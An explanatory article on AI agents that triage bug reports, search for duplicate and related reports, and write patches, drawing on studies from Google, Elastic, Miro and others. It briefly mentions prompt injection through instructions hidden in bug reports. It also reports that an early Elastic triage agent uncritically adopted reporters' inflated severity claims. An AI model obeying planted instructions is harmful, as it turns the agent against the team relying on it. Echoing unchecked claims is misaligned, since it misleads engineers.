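# AI agents that triage bug reports, find related reports and propose fixes

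## How a bug report becomes a fix, and where agents enter

A bug report, filed by a person or a machine, records that software is misbehaving. Teams also call it an issue or a ticket. They keep it in a bug tracker, a shared database such as Jira, Bugzilla or GitHub Issues, until someone fixes the fault or decides not to. Large projects receive more reports than their engineers can comfortably read. Researchers have been trying to automate parts of bug handling for two decades. Companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft now run AI agents that sort incoming reports, look for earlier reports of the same fault and write code changes for engineers to approve.

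An agent here is a language model that works in steps. At each step, the model writes a short note on what to do next and picks a tool. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair agent at Google with five tools, which let it search the code, view a file, edit a file, run tests and declare the job finished. This cycle of reasoning, acting on the code, reading the result and trying again is the repair loop, which researchers also call the ReAct pattern. A chatbot that answers one question about some code, without using tools or revising its answer, is not an agent in this sense.

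### One report, from the customer to the release

The stages in this section come from *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (Torun, Demircan and colleagues, 2025), which describes how teams handle bugs by hand and then proposes a process with agents at every stage. The proposal is a design rather than a description of a running system, and real teams merge or skip stages. In the invented example used here, a customer of a shopping app taps Pay, sees nothing happen, taps again, and later finds two charges on her card. The shop sorts its reports before anyone tries to reproduce a bug, whereas the paper puts reproduction first in both the manual process and the one with agents.

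The customer writes to the shop, "You charged me twice for one order." *Learning Software Bug Reports* (Long, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical report as having a title, a priority and severity, a status, an assignee and a description with steps to reproduce the fault. Her message has very little of this. It omits her phone model, the app version and, most importantly, that she tapped twice. Support staff would normally write back and wait, perhaps for days. An agent can immediately ask her what she did and what she expected, and get the phone model and version from the app's own data. But if the agent rewrites her message and adds a step she never described, everyone who works on the report afterwards looks for the wrong fault. This is a good reason to keep her original words beside the improved version, as Torun and colleagues would.

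Anyone can file a bug report and hide instructions to the agent in it. Wrongly following instructions found in material the agent is reading is called prompt injection.

The next step is triage, a term that *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces to French military medicine. Triage means deciding whether a report is valid, how serious it is, whether it is new and who should handle it. The double charge might be a temporary hold that the bank releases the next day. In that case the report is invalid, the code can stay as it is, and support staff explain the hold to the customer. If the charge is real, it costs people money and deserves a high severity, although two engineers may well rate the same complaint differently.

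An agent doing triage reads the report's title, description, and any logs, along with past reports and who resolved them. It then labels the report and suggests a team. If it wrongly marks a report invalid, an engineer may never see it, and customers go on paying twice. Sending a report to the wrong team delays the fix, because the app team passes it to the payments team, which may pass it back. Engineers call this bug tossing. In Torun and colleagues' design, a manager still decides whether a valid bug is worth fixing.

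Teams want help with triage because they receive so many reports. In *Who Should Fix This Bug?*, Anvik, Hiew and Murphy (2006) counted 3,426 reports to Eclipse, an open-source programming tool, in the first four months of 2005. Of these, 1,190 were judged invalid, duplicate, impossible to reproduce or not worth fixing. At an assumed five minutes per report, triage would have taken about two person-hours a day.

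Two measures describe how well a person or program sorts reports. Precision is the share of positive calls that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the sorter finds. If a program flags only one report as invalid, and does so correctly, but misses fifty other invalid reports, its precision is 100% and its recall is about 2%.

The agent then searches for earlier reports. Suppose another customer wrote last week, "Two payments on my statement, one pair of shoes." The new message is then a duplicate report, because the earlier one covers the same fault, though the two share hardly any words. Suppose also that an old report describes a gift-card screen that sent two emails after a double tap. That fault was different, but its fix shows how the team made another screen ignore a repeated request. An old report like this, which can help explain or fix the new one without being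 a duplicate, is a related report. A missed duplicate can lead two engineers to work on the same bug. A false match is usually worse, because the team closes the new report and loses track of a separate fault. Torun and colleagues treat the search as a step to repeat, which is sensible because later stages turn up facts, such as the second tap, that make a better query.

Before changing anything, an engineer wants to see the bug happen. Torun and colleagues cite a count across four large open-source projects in which 13% to 24% of reports could not be reproduced. The developer's machine may differ from the customer's, and some faults depend on timing so precise that trying to observe them makes them disappear. Ideally, this stage produces a reproduction test, which researchers also call a fail-to-pass test. It is a small program that fails while the bug exists and passes once someone has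 fixed it. For the shopping app, the test could place an order in a simulated shop, send two taps a fifth of a second apart and check that the customer paid only once.

Reporters rarely supply such a test in either open-source or company projects, according to *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (2025), so an agent often has to write its own from the description. The test may be based on a misreading of the report, in which case the agent will fix the wrong problem. The test may also be flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, which is a real risk when the fault depends on the time between two taps.

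Next, the agent looks for the faulty code by searching for words from the report, opening the files that turn up and following the calls from one to another. The customer's complaint contains no names from the code, and many other reports contain few or none. Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, sampled 2,000 bug fixes at the company and found that 18% of the bug descriptions contained two or more words that looked like code names. The share was about 60% in SWE-bench, a public collection of bugs from open-source Python projects. In the example, the app leaves the Pay button active after the first tap, and the server accepts a second payment without checking whether the customer has already paid for the order. An agent that finds only the button problem will leave the server problem unfixed.

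The agent now writes a patch, the code change that it proposes as a fix (Meta calls it a diff). Suppose the patch disables the button for one second after a tap. The reproduction test passes, but a phone that loses its connection may automatically resend the payment request ten seconds later, and the server will charge the card again. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct only if it meets the actual requirement. The button patch is plausible but not correct. A correct patch would make the server refuse a second payment for the same order.

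A language model's output varies between runs, so teams often let an agent attempt the same bug several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises with k, but someone still has to pick the good patch from the attempts.

Most teams send every proposed change through continuous integration (CI), a system that automatically builds the software and runs its tests. CI catches a patch that fixes payments but breaks refunds, if there is a test for refunds. Google has experimented with two further filters around its agent. Abstention means skipping a bug before attempting any repair. Patch validation runs automatic checks on the finished patch to determine whether an engineer sees it. An LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's output, may do some of the checking. Each filter can block a fix that would have worked or let through one that wastes an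 engineer's time.

A patch that survives becomes a pull request, a change submitted for review before it joins the shared code. The code owner, the engineer or team responsible for that part of the code, must approve it. For the server fix, that is the payments team. Poor patches waste reviewers' time, and Cambronero and colleagues worry as much about the loss of trust, since an engineer who has read ten bad proposals may not look carefully at the next one.

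The merge rate, which Meta calls the land rate, is the share of proposed patches that engineers accept into the shared code. It means little without its denominator. Suppose an agent receives 100 bugs, abstains from 60 and shows engineers 20 patches, of which they merge 10. The rate is 50% when divided by the patches shown, 25% when divided by the 40 bugs the agent tried, and 10% when divided by the 100 bugs it received.

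After the merge, the operations team releases the new version, and support staff ask the customer whether the problem is fixed. If it isn't, someone reopens the report. An error in the fix that gets this far reaches every user of the app. For example, a server check that compares customer and price instead of order numbers would stop customers from deliberately buying the same shirt twice. Companies differ in how many of these steps an agent may take without a person's approval.

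### History: sorting by text, repairing by search

Today's agents combine two lines of research that were separate for years. In one, programs suggested which developer should handle a bug report but did not change the code. Cubranic and Murphy (2004), in *Automatic bug triage using text categorization*, treated this as document sorting. Their program learns from old reports which descriptions go with which developer, then predicts a name for each new report. Anvik and colleagues later built a classifier that used the word frequencies in each report to suggest a short list of developers. A human triager chose from the list because the classifier had no information about workloads or holidays.

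Early automated program repair worked from the code and ignored the text of bug reports. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) presented the method behind a system called GenProg. The method needs at least one test that fails because of the bug and others that already pass. GenProg randomly deletes statements, swaps them or inserts copies of them, mostly near the lines that the failing test runs. It favours variants that pass more tests, combines and alters them again, and stops when one passes every test. The paper's small example program computes greatest common divisors but never halts on 0 and 55. One variant prints the second number, which passes that test but gives 1029 instead of 21 for 1071 and 1029. The tests that already passed are included to rule out such variants.

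Later systems learned fixes from past code changes, and *HAFixAgent* (2025) lists two, Getafix and SapFix, that went into production before language models. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) credits SWE-agent, a 2024 research system, with the design now in general use, in which a model reads the report, moves through the code, edits files and runs commands. Such an agent can start from a customer's sentence, as the classifiers did, and produce a patch, as GenProg did. It can start without a failing test but does much better with one.

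### Three kinds of input

That last difference matters for nearly every measurement of these systems, because their inputs fall into three kinds.

A bug report written by a person describes symptoms in that person's own words. It may be vague or mistaken, and the behavior it describes may be intended.

Crash and sanitizer reports come from machines. When a program crashes, other software can save a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at that moment, usually with file names and line numbers. A sanitizer watches a running program for particular errors, such as reading memory it should not touch or two parts of the program changing the same data at once. Google's null pointer reports also come from machines, and contain the stack trace from a program that tried to use an object that was not there.

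When a bug arrives as a failing test, the input is the test and its failure log, often directly from CI. This category overlaps with machine reports. Rondon and colleagues, for example, show a report from a Google tool that looks for tests whose results depend on the order they run in. The report lists the failing test, the test that must run first for it to pass, and the commands that reproduce the failure.

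A stack trace shows an agent where to start looking in the code. A test lets an agent check its own patch and try again if it fails, whereas an agent with only the customer's complaint must first guess what a successful fix would do. Much of the triage is also unnecessary, since nobody has to ask whether the crash happened. Cambronero and colleagues did not study abstention on machine-made reports because they assumed that a report with a trace or a test was fit for repair. These bugs can still be hard to fix, because a trace marks the line where the program stopped, and the mistake may be far from it. An agent can prevent the crash by skipping that line without fixing the mistake that left an object missing.

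Researchers test agents on the more manageable reports, even among those written by people. Rondon and colleagues began with bugs that Google had already fixed and left out every report from outside the company. They then dropped reports with screenshots or video and bugs whose fix ran to 150 lines or more, and required a working test for each remaining bug, which left 78 human-written reports. Cambronero and colleagues selected their 174 reports in a similar way, hiding each test from the agent and using it to grade the patch. The shopping customer's message would not have entered either set, because it came from outside the company and had no test.

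## Sorting incoming reports: validity, severity and routing

A triage program makes three separate predictions about each bug report, for validity, urgency and routing. Validity is a yes-or-no question. Urgency is a choice from a short ordered list, such as low, medium and high. Routing is a choice from a long list of teams or developers, which changes as people leave and teams merge. A program may do well at one of these and badly at another, so a single accuracy figure for triage as a whole can be misleading.

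Each prediction also needs a definition, because people disagree about what counts as a bug. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) gives unusually clear definitions for EDK II, open-source firmware that starts a computer before the operating system loads. A report is invalid if it is spam, a question about how to use the software, a description of something that works as designed, or too incomplete to investigate. High priority covers crashes, corrupted data, build failures that stop everyone, and security holes that matter in firmware. A bug with a workaround is medium priority, and a cosmetic one is low. Priority is how soon a bug needs fixing, while severity is how much harm it does, so a misspelt company name on a home page can be low in severity but high in priority.

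### Routing to a team or a developer

Miro, which makes an online whiteboard, has nearly 100 engineering teams, and its bugs often went from team to team before anyone fixed them. *How Miro uses Amazon Bedrock to boost software bug routing accuracy*, by Pavlov, Romantsov and colleagues, describes the tool that Miro built with Amazon Web Services to stop this. A user posts a report in a Slack channel, sometimes with a screenshot or screen recording, which a model turns into text. The model does this poorly without context about which part of Miro is shown, so the tool first searches the product documentation for the relevant feature and adds the results to the prompt.

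The tool then searches resolved tickets, help articles and technical documents for related material and adds it to the report. Looking up documents and adding them to a model's input is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Finally, a language model reads the expanded report and a written description of every team's responsibilities. It returns a ranked list of up to five teams, each with a reason and a confidence of high, medium or low. The report goes to the first team unless the user picks another.

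For the double charge, such a tool might find the old gift-card ticket and a description that lists card charges and refunds as the payments team's responsibility. It would then rank the payments team first and the app team second, explaining that the complaint is about a charge but that a button in the app may have caused it.

Miro describes its teams in plain English text files. When two teams merge, someone edits a file and the change applies to the next report. Miro's earlier tool used a fine-tuned model (one trained further on the company's own examples), and its performance degraded quickly. A fine-tuned model needs retraining whenever the organization changes, and a new team has no past reports to train it on.

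The new tool's first choice was right for over 75% of reports, and the right team was among its first three choices for 95%. The test used reports written by people, but the post doesn't give the number of reports. These results are a good argument for showing a list, since in up to a fifth of cases the right team is among the first three but not first. Pavlov and colleagues also report six times fewer reassignments for customer support requests and a median time to resolution five times shorter. These gains are large, but Miro and its supplier reported them without a comparison group, and other changes at the company may have contributed.

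Assigning a report to one person is harder than assigning it to a team. In *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, Kiashemshaki, Khosravani and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, on old reports from two open-source projects. Each example paired an instruction to name the best developer for a report with the name on record. The model read only the report's title and description, and software restricted its answers to a list of known developers. On 1,612 Eclipse reports, its first choice was right 15.6% of the time, and the right name was among its first ten 47.5% of the time. On about 11,050 Mozilla reports, the figures were 1.3% and 75.3%.

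The Mozilla result is odd. Letting the model suggest two developers instead of one raises the score from 1.3% to 74.3%, but allowing eight more adds only one percentage point. The paper attributes the jump to developers with few past bugs and to reports that several people could plausibly handle. Those factors would normally make the score rise gradually, as it does for Eclipse. A quirk in the data or output format seems more likely, perhaps a generic account that the model repeatedly ranks first.

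The same method did much better on reports from January to June 2025. Its first choice was right for 83% of Eclipse reports and 61.5% of Mozilla reports, though the test was small, with 200 reports per project. The older collections cover eight years of Eclipse and more than twenty of Mozilla, so the model had to choose among many people who had joined and left over that time. A company assigning new bugs to its current staff has a problem more like the six-month one.

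### Judging whether a report is real, and how serious

Elastic, which sells search and security software, pays outsiders who report security holes in its products through a bug bounty program hosted by HackerOne. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, and most of that time goes to reports that Elastic rejects. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an agent that does the first reading for about $2 a report.

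The agent summarizes the claim, decides whether it is a security problem, and considers whether anyone could realistically exploit it. It then checks the product and version, scores the severity, judges whether software could reproduce the attack, and recommends what to do. Finally, it rereads its analysis for bias. Elastic considers realistic exploitation the most important question. For example, if a report shows that an administrator can read every document in a database, the agent has to work out who the attacker would be, what access that person already has, and whether the attack needs an unusual setting. The report is invalid because administrators can read those documents anyway.

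The agent rates severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard formula that turns facts such as the access an attacker needs into a number. Reporters tend to describe their findings as serious, and in over 30% of analyses, early versions of the agent adopted a report's language without checking it. Elastic therefore added a second reviewer, also a language model, which scores the report before it sees the first analysis. If the two conclusions differ fundamentally, the report goes to an engineer with both assessments attached. In testing, the second review caught problems such as inflated scores in roughly 15% of cases.

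Much of the work went into writing rules about Elastic's own products. Some of these products fetch data from other addresses by design, which a general-purpose model can mistake for a vulnerability. Another rule covers denial-of-service reports. Elastic treats a crash caused by a single crafted request as a bug, but considers flooding a server with thousands of requests out of scope. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports it receives describe flooding. The engineers found such rules by running the agent on old reports with known outcomes and studying its mistakes. On a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of this raised accuracy from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. They then ran the agent on the full history of 3,317 reports and found errors that had not shown up in the sample. For example, the agent had been too skeptical about cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants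 code in a web page that other people open.

In the final test, the agent's decisions matched human decisions on 85% of 764 security reports from outsiders. Elastic had calibrated the rules on its whole report history, so the test reports probably helped shape those rules, and the agent may do worse on new reports. Elastic accepts that results on new reports matter more, but it had been running the agent on them for only several weeks. It also doesn't report recall, so nobody outside the company can tell how many real vulnerabilities the agent would have dismissed.

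Elastic argues that the agent's accuracy affects efficiency and not safety, because an engineer makes the final decision on every report. That is true only if engineers carefully read the reports the agent rejects, but the agent is meant to let them spend less time on those reports. Elastic also assumes that some outsiders will write reports to manipulate the agent, a danger covered in a later section.

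Siavash and colleagues tested ten language models on all three predictions, using a much smaller set of 75 reports that contributors filed on GitHub. Four of the 75 were invalid. The best model found one of the four and wrongly flagged one valid report, for an accuracy of 94.7%. Calling every report valid would have been equally accurate, since 71 of the 75 were valid.

The best model matched the maintainers' priority label for 67.1% of the 75 reports, compared with 42.7% for a program that always answers "medium". The researchers then gave the models similar reports from the project's old bug tracker as extra examples. Nine of the ten models got worse, and the best fell to 54.2%, apparently because the maintainers had used the priority labels differently in the old tracker.

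Assignment results looked far better, with the best model naming the right developer for 36 of 37 reports (97.3%). However, its prompt contained hints that linked particular kinds of bug in particular parts of the code to named developers. With so few reports and such specific hints, the score is weak evidence of how well the model would do without the hints. The paper's claim that triage time fell from almost 11 days to about 7 minutes is even weaker, because the 11 days is the average time a report waited before someone assigned it, while the 7 minutes is the computing time for all 37 reports. Maintainers would still have to notice the program's answer and act on it.

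A reporter whose report is invalid still has a problem, and the reply they need depends on why the report is invalid. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (Gön, Dinç and colleagues, 2026) lists seven causes, including a wrong setting, an old version of the software, a fault in someone else's product and a request for a new feature. On 188 invalid reports about the Brave web browser, the best set-up for naming the cause had an F1 score of 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Models also wrote replies, and an LLM judge accepted 68.9% of those from the best set-up for this task, which could search the web.

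### Why past decisions are a poor yardstick

Nearly all of these scores measure how often a program matches a previously recorded answer, which may itself be wrong. Gön and colleagues reread a random sample of 302 reports that the Brave project had labelled invalid. They judged that 60 of them, about 20%, described real defects, and they could not decide about another 23. They also cite an earlier analysis of 7,000 reports from five open-source projects, in which 33.8% of the reports labelled as bugs were not bugs.

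A perfect sorter would correctly mark as valid about 20 of every 100 reports that Brave had labelled invalid. The test would count all 20 as errors, while a sorter that had learned to repeat the maintainers' mistakes would score 100%.

Careful rereading helps, but it doesn't produce certain answers. Two of the researchers independently chose a category for each Brave report, and their agreement was 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Gön and colleagues point out that this limits any model's measured performance, since some of its "errors" are reports on which people also disagree.

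Routing labels can also go out of date, since a team named last year may no longer exist. Kiashemshaki and colleagues note that the developer on record is often not the one who fixed the bug. When two developers are equally able to fix a bug, a test that accepts only one of them will count the other as a wrong answer.

*How AI Reduced Customer Bug Triage*, by Sethuraman, Ghose and colleagues, describes a tool at the business software company Salesforce that classifies customer-reported bugs with a small model trained on years of engineers' decisions. The tool shows its evidence and a confidence score, and bugs with low scores go to manual review. Engineers' corrections become new training data, which should slow the kind of decline that Miro saw. Salesforce measures how often engineers accept the tool's predictions, and about 90% went through unchanged, though the post doesn't say out of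 how many. That rate can overstate accuracy, because high-confidence predictions can go through automatically and a busy engineer may accept a plausible label without checking it.

### Unequal costs

Measuring agreement also gives every mistake the same weight. In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are critical, like the double charge. A program escalates some to an engineer and dismisses the rest. It makes the right choice for 950, so it is 95% accurate. But it dismisses 6 of the 20 critical reports, and its other 44 mistakes are ordinary reports that it escalates. Its recall for critical reports is therefore 70% (14 of 20), and its precision is about 24% (14 of the 58 reports it escalates).

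Suppose escalating an ordinary report wastes $50 of an engineer's time, while dismissing a critical one costs $20,000 in refunds and lost customers. The table compares this program with three alternatives.

| Method (invented numbers) | Accuracy | Critical reports dismissed | Ordinary reports escalated | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 98% | 20 | 0 | $400,000 |
| The program above | 95% | 6 | 44 | $122,200 |
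| A more cautious program | 90% | 1 | 99 | $24,950 |
| Escalate everything | 2% | 0 | 980 | $49,000 |

Dismissing every report is the most accurate method but by far the most expensive. The 95% program costs more than twice as much as having an engineer read all 1,000 reports. The cautious program makes twice as many mistakes as the 95% program but costs about a fifth as much.

The same costs determine how sure a program should be before it dismisses a report. If p is the chance that a report is critical, dismissing it costs p × $20,000 on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × $50. The two are equal when p is 50/20,050, or about 0.25%, so the program should dismiss a report only if the chance that it is critical is below about 1 in 400. If the program gives its confidence only as "high" or "low", someone must check how often each turns out to be right before using this threshold.

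Siavash and colleagues made a choice of this kind when they told their models to call a report valid if in doubt. A company choosing its own threshold would need to know how many critical reports its program dismisses. Critical reports are rare, so measuring this takes a large test. If a test includes only 20 critical reports, one more miss lowers recall by five percentage points.

### Machine-written reports

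Companies want cheap triage partly because reports have become easier to write. Elastic's bounty program used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year. In the first half of 2026 it received over 1,390, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and Elastic attributes the rise to language models. An engineer would need about 700 to 1,400 hours to read them all, at 30 to 60 minutes each. The agent would cost about $2,800 for the same reports, and less in practice because HackerOne's own AI screens them first.

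Bounties may be a special case because they pay for reports. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 120,918 bug reports that people and AI tools filed with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Two language models labelled the reports, and human reviewers settled the disagreements. The share with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but the total number of reports stayed roughly the same. The true share is probably higher, since the study could not count reports from people who hid their use of AI. The study also excluded almost all projects with more than 4,000 issues over the period, where a surge in reports would be easiest to see.

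In most of these cases, a person had run into a bug and used AI to diagnose it, suggest a fix or write it up. Reports of bugs that AI itself had found were rarer, but rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

About 51% of AI-involved reports were highly complete, compared with 34% of other reports, though the gap shrank to about 9 percentage points when Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter. Yet among the reports that maintainers ruled on, those involving AI were no more likely to be valid. A triage program trained on older reports to treat a thorough description as a sign of validity may therefore overrate newer ones. The odds of a valid verdict were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce the bug, but using AI to write the report had no measurable effect. Even so, maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers that AI had clearly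 written (about 24%), compared with 5% of other reproducers.

Maintainers often left AI-found bugs unexamined. Of 160 such reports closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no follow-up comment. A future program trained on these closures would be learning from reports that perhaps nobody checked.

The quality of machine-written reports is also changing. Liu and colleagues report that curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By April the share was back to about 16%, and by October curl's maintainer described the reports as high in both volume and quality. Such changes can make an agent's rules outdated. Elastic's agent, for example, requires more evidence for kinds of report that Elastic has rarely accepted. Its rules don't yet update from new outcomes, so if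 outsiders start sending better reports of those kinds, the agent will keep requiring the extra evidence until an engineer changes the rules.

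## Finding duplicates and related reports

A valid report may describe a fault that the team already knows about, and how often this happens depends on the project. *GitBugs* (Patil, Tao and Jadon, 2025) contains over 150,000 bug reports from nine open-source projects. The share of duplicates ranged from 2.0% for HBase, a database, to 28.2% for VS Code, a code editor. The share can be much higher when crashes are reported automatically. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 72% of crash reports for the IntelliJ programming tools were duplicates.

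Teams search for duplicate and related reports in two stages. A fast, rough search picks perhaps 5 to 50 candidates, and a slower model compares those with the new report. They narrow the list first because, in a tracker with 85,000 reports, a language model would need 85,000 comparisons to check each new report against every old one.

### Building the shortlist

The query is usually the new report's title and description. An agent can add facts it has learned since, such as the name of the screen where the fault happened. Some facts make the results worse. If the agent adds a customer's phone model to a complaint about a double charge, the search will favour old reports about that phone.

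One search looks for shared words. Its usual scoring formula, BM25, gives an old report points for each query word it contains, with more points for rare words. Each repeat of a word adds less, and a long report needs more matches than a short one to reach the same score. BM25 works well when two reports quote the same error code, but badly for the double charge, because the customer's message and last week's "two payments" report share only the word "one".

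A second search compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. "Charged twice" and "two payments" should get a high score. However, two error codes that differ by one digit can also get similar embeddings, while BM25 would treat them as different terms.

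The two searches score reports on different scales, so adding their scores makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only each report's position in the lists:

score(d) = sum over lists of 1 / (k + rank of d)

Here d is an old report and k is a constant, usually 60. A report that comes 1st in one list and 8th in the other scores 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311. A report that comes 3rd in both lists scores 2/63 = 0.0317, so it ranks higher. If k were 0, the first report would score 1.125 and the second 0.667. A large k therefore favours reports that both searches rank fairly high.

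This can give too much weight to appearing in both lists. A report that ranks 1st by meaning but is missing from the keyword list scores 1/61 = 0.0164, less than one that ranks 50th in both (2/110 = 0.0182). The "two payments" report could lose its place this way.

The usual measure of a shortlist is recall at k, the share of true matches that appear among the first k results. (This k is not the constant in the fusion formula.) When Patil and colleagues tried an embedding search on 300 reports, using only their one-line summaries, recall at 10 was 61% for known duplicates.

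An old report is much more useful to a repair agent if it links to the commit (saved code change) that fixed the fault, but developers often forget to record this link. *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (Morgan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to recover missing links in three collections of open-source projects. The inputs were human-written tracker entries, including feature requests as well as bug reports. The best embedding search found 82% to 88% of the right commits in its first ten results, compared with 70% to 77% for BM25.

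Combining the two raised recall at 20 from 86.1% to 86.5% in one collection and from 90.2% to 91.3% in another, but lowered it from 90.9% to 89.4% in the third. Morgan and colleagues are therefore wrong to call the improvement consistent. Their test may also be easier than the real task, because they used commits whose messages named the report and then deleted the report number. Developers who forget the number may also write vaguer messages.

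### Comparing the candidates

The comparing model, or reranker, reads the new report alongside the shortlist and puts the best match first. It cannot recover a duplicate that the search left out. Morgan and colleagues gave nine rerankers the same 20 candidate commits for each report. In one collection, those 20 included a correct commit for 91.6% of reports, so no reranker could score higher. The rerankers there put a correct commit first for between 8.7% and 84.2% of reports.

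The top score in that collection came from RCLinker, a 2015 program that combines the predictions of many small decision trees. It narrowly beat GPT-5.1 in two of the three collections and narrowly lost in the third. But RCLinker also used dates and the names of the people involved, while GPT-5.1 received only the text of the report and the commit messages. A team using a language model could easily give it the dates and names too.

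A shortlist can vary in length. *PROBE* (2026), which studies bugs that coding agents find, describes a filter that sends a pair of findings to a language model if any of six similarity measures reaches its threshold. On pairs held back for testing, the filter kept 472 of 474 duplicates. These findings include a file and line numbers, so two that refer to the same lines are easy to match, but a customer's complaint has no such location.

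Siavash and colleagues combined all these steps in their triage program for EDK II. For each of the 75 GitHub reports, the program ranked the other 74 with BM25 and an embedding search, fused the two rankings to choose five candidates, and used a language model to decide whether the report was a duplicate. The instructions defined duplicates as reports with the same root cause in the same component. A shared topic was not enough, and the model had to answer no if in doubt.

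None of the 75 reports was labelled a duplicate, so at first every report that a model flagged counted as an error. The researchers then read the flagged reports by hand and found two genuine duplicate pairs. Nearly every model found one of the two pairs, for a recall of 50%, and three did so without any false positives. According to the paper, those three had flagged nothing in the first test, but their accuracy of 97.3% there corresponds to two flagged reports out of 75. These were probably the two reports in the pair they had correctly found, in which case the first test counted correct flags as errors.

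Two pairs are too few to measure recall, and the true figure is probably below 50%. The researchers looked for duplicates only among reports that a model had flagged, so they would not have counted a pair that every model missed. They also left out the project's 2,535 older reports, which might well contain duplicates of new ones. When they added confirmed duplicates from the old tracker as examples, precision fell for seven of the ten models, including GPT-4o, where it fell from 28% to 7%.

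### Matching crash reports

Crash reports include stack traces, which allow a simpler method. *GPTrace* (2025) describes tools that compute a hash, a short code derived from the whole trace or its top few lines, and group crashes with the same hash. This is fast, but a single different line changes the hash. Al Mamun and colleagues show two reports of the same fault in NetBeans, a programming tool, with traces that share only four lines. They also show two Eclipse reports of different faults with the same error, the same top line and 27 identical consecutive lines further down. Hashing only the top line would group these two reports together.

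dedupT keeps roughly the top ten lines of each stack trace, because earlier research found that the function needing a fix is usually among them if it appears in the trace at all. It uses a general embedding model that was trained further on pairs of traces to place traces of the same fault close together and traces of different faults far apart. A small network then scores how well the new report matches each old one. Old reports of the same fault form a group, and the group's score is that of its best-matching member.

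The data covered about 355,000 crash reports from Eclipse, NetBeans, Gnome and Ubuntu, filed between 1998 and 2018, with engineers' past decisions as the right answers. dedupT ranked the right group first for 68% to 74% of duplicates, depending on the project, and in the top ten for 84% to 92%. Its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for TraceSim, the strongest older method. MRR is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right group, so it is 1 if the right group always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

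Al Mamun and colleagues also tried a pipeline with no training on stack traces. A general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI retrieved 20 reports, and GPT-4o reordered them. The NetBeans figures in the table come from a sample of 200 reports.

| Method | Ubuntu: right group first | Ubuntu: MRR | NetBeans: right group first | NetBeans: MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General embeddings alone | 0% | 0.118 | 0% | 0.121 |
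| General embeddings, then GPT-4o | 42.7% | 0.584 | 42.2% | 0.586 |
| dedupT (trained on stack traces) | 74.4% | 0.786 | 65.1% | 0.752 |

dedupT was also faster, at about 2 seconds per report instead of 30. It had thousands of labelled duplicates to learn from, though, while GPT-4o had none, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A newer model might narrow the gap.

The general search's scores, in the top row of the table, are hard to believe. The search never put the right group first and put it in the first five only about 10% of the time. Yet GPT-4o, choosing from the same 20 reports, put the right group in its first five for 76% of Ubuntu reports and 83% of the NetBeans sample. The search must have found the right group at least that often but nearly always ranked it below fifth. This suggests a mistake in how the test ordered or scored the results. Poor retrieval therefore doesn't explain most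 of GPT-4o's shortfall on Ubuntu, since the right group was often available and GPT-4o ranked another one above it.

In a further test, one of the researchers reviewed dedupT's suggestions for 100 Eclipse crashes, comparing the error and the top ten lines of each trace. He accepted a match for 93, and 89 of those agreed with the project's records. The other four may be false matches or gaps in the records. Each decision took 72 seconds on average. All 100 crashes had an earlier duplicate, so the test didn't measure how often a person would match a new fault to an old group.

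A separate measurement gives some idea of that risk. Given a random duplicate and a random new fault, dedupT scores the duplicate's best match higher 89% to 93% of the time. In the other 7% to 11% of pairs, the new fault looks more like a duplicate than the real duplicate does.

### Link, merge or leave alone

After comparing two reports, the agent can merge them, link them or leave the new one alone. Merging closes the new report and points readers to the old one. Linking keeps both open and records that they may be connected.

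Engineers usually notice a missed duplicate when two of them end up working on the same code. A false merge is harder to notice, because the team fixes the fault in the earlier report and tells both reporters that their problem is solved. Nobody looks for the fault the second reporter described unless she complains again.

False merges are hard to avoid because duplicates share a cause, while most reports describe only symptoms. Suppose a third customer of the shopping app reports seeing two charges for one order, as the first customer did. Her cause is different: the shop charged her card once, but the order history page lists every payment twice. If the agent merges the reports, the team will make the server refuse second payments and close both reports, but the page will still list payments twice.

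Reports of the same fault can also describe different symptoms. An accountant at the shop reports that the nightly export stops at order 5512. The export fails because that order has two payments, which the server accepted without checking. The same fault caused the double charge, but the accountant doesn't mention a customer, card or button, so keyword and embedding searches are unlikely to connect the two reports until someone finds the cause.

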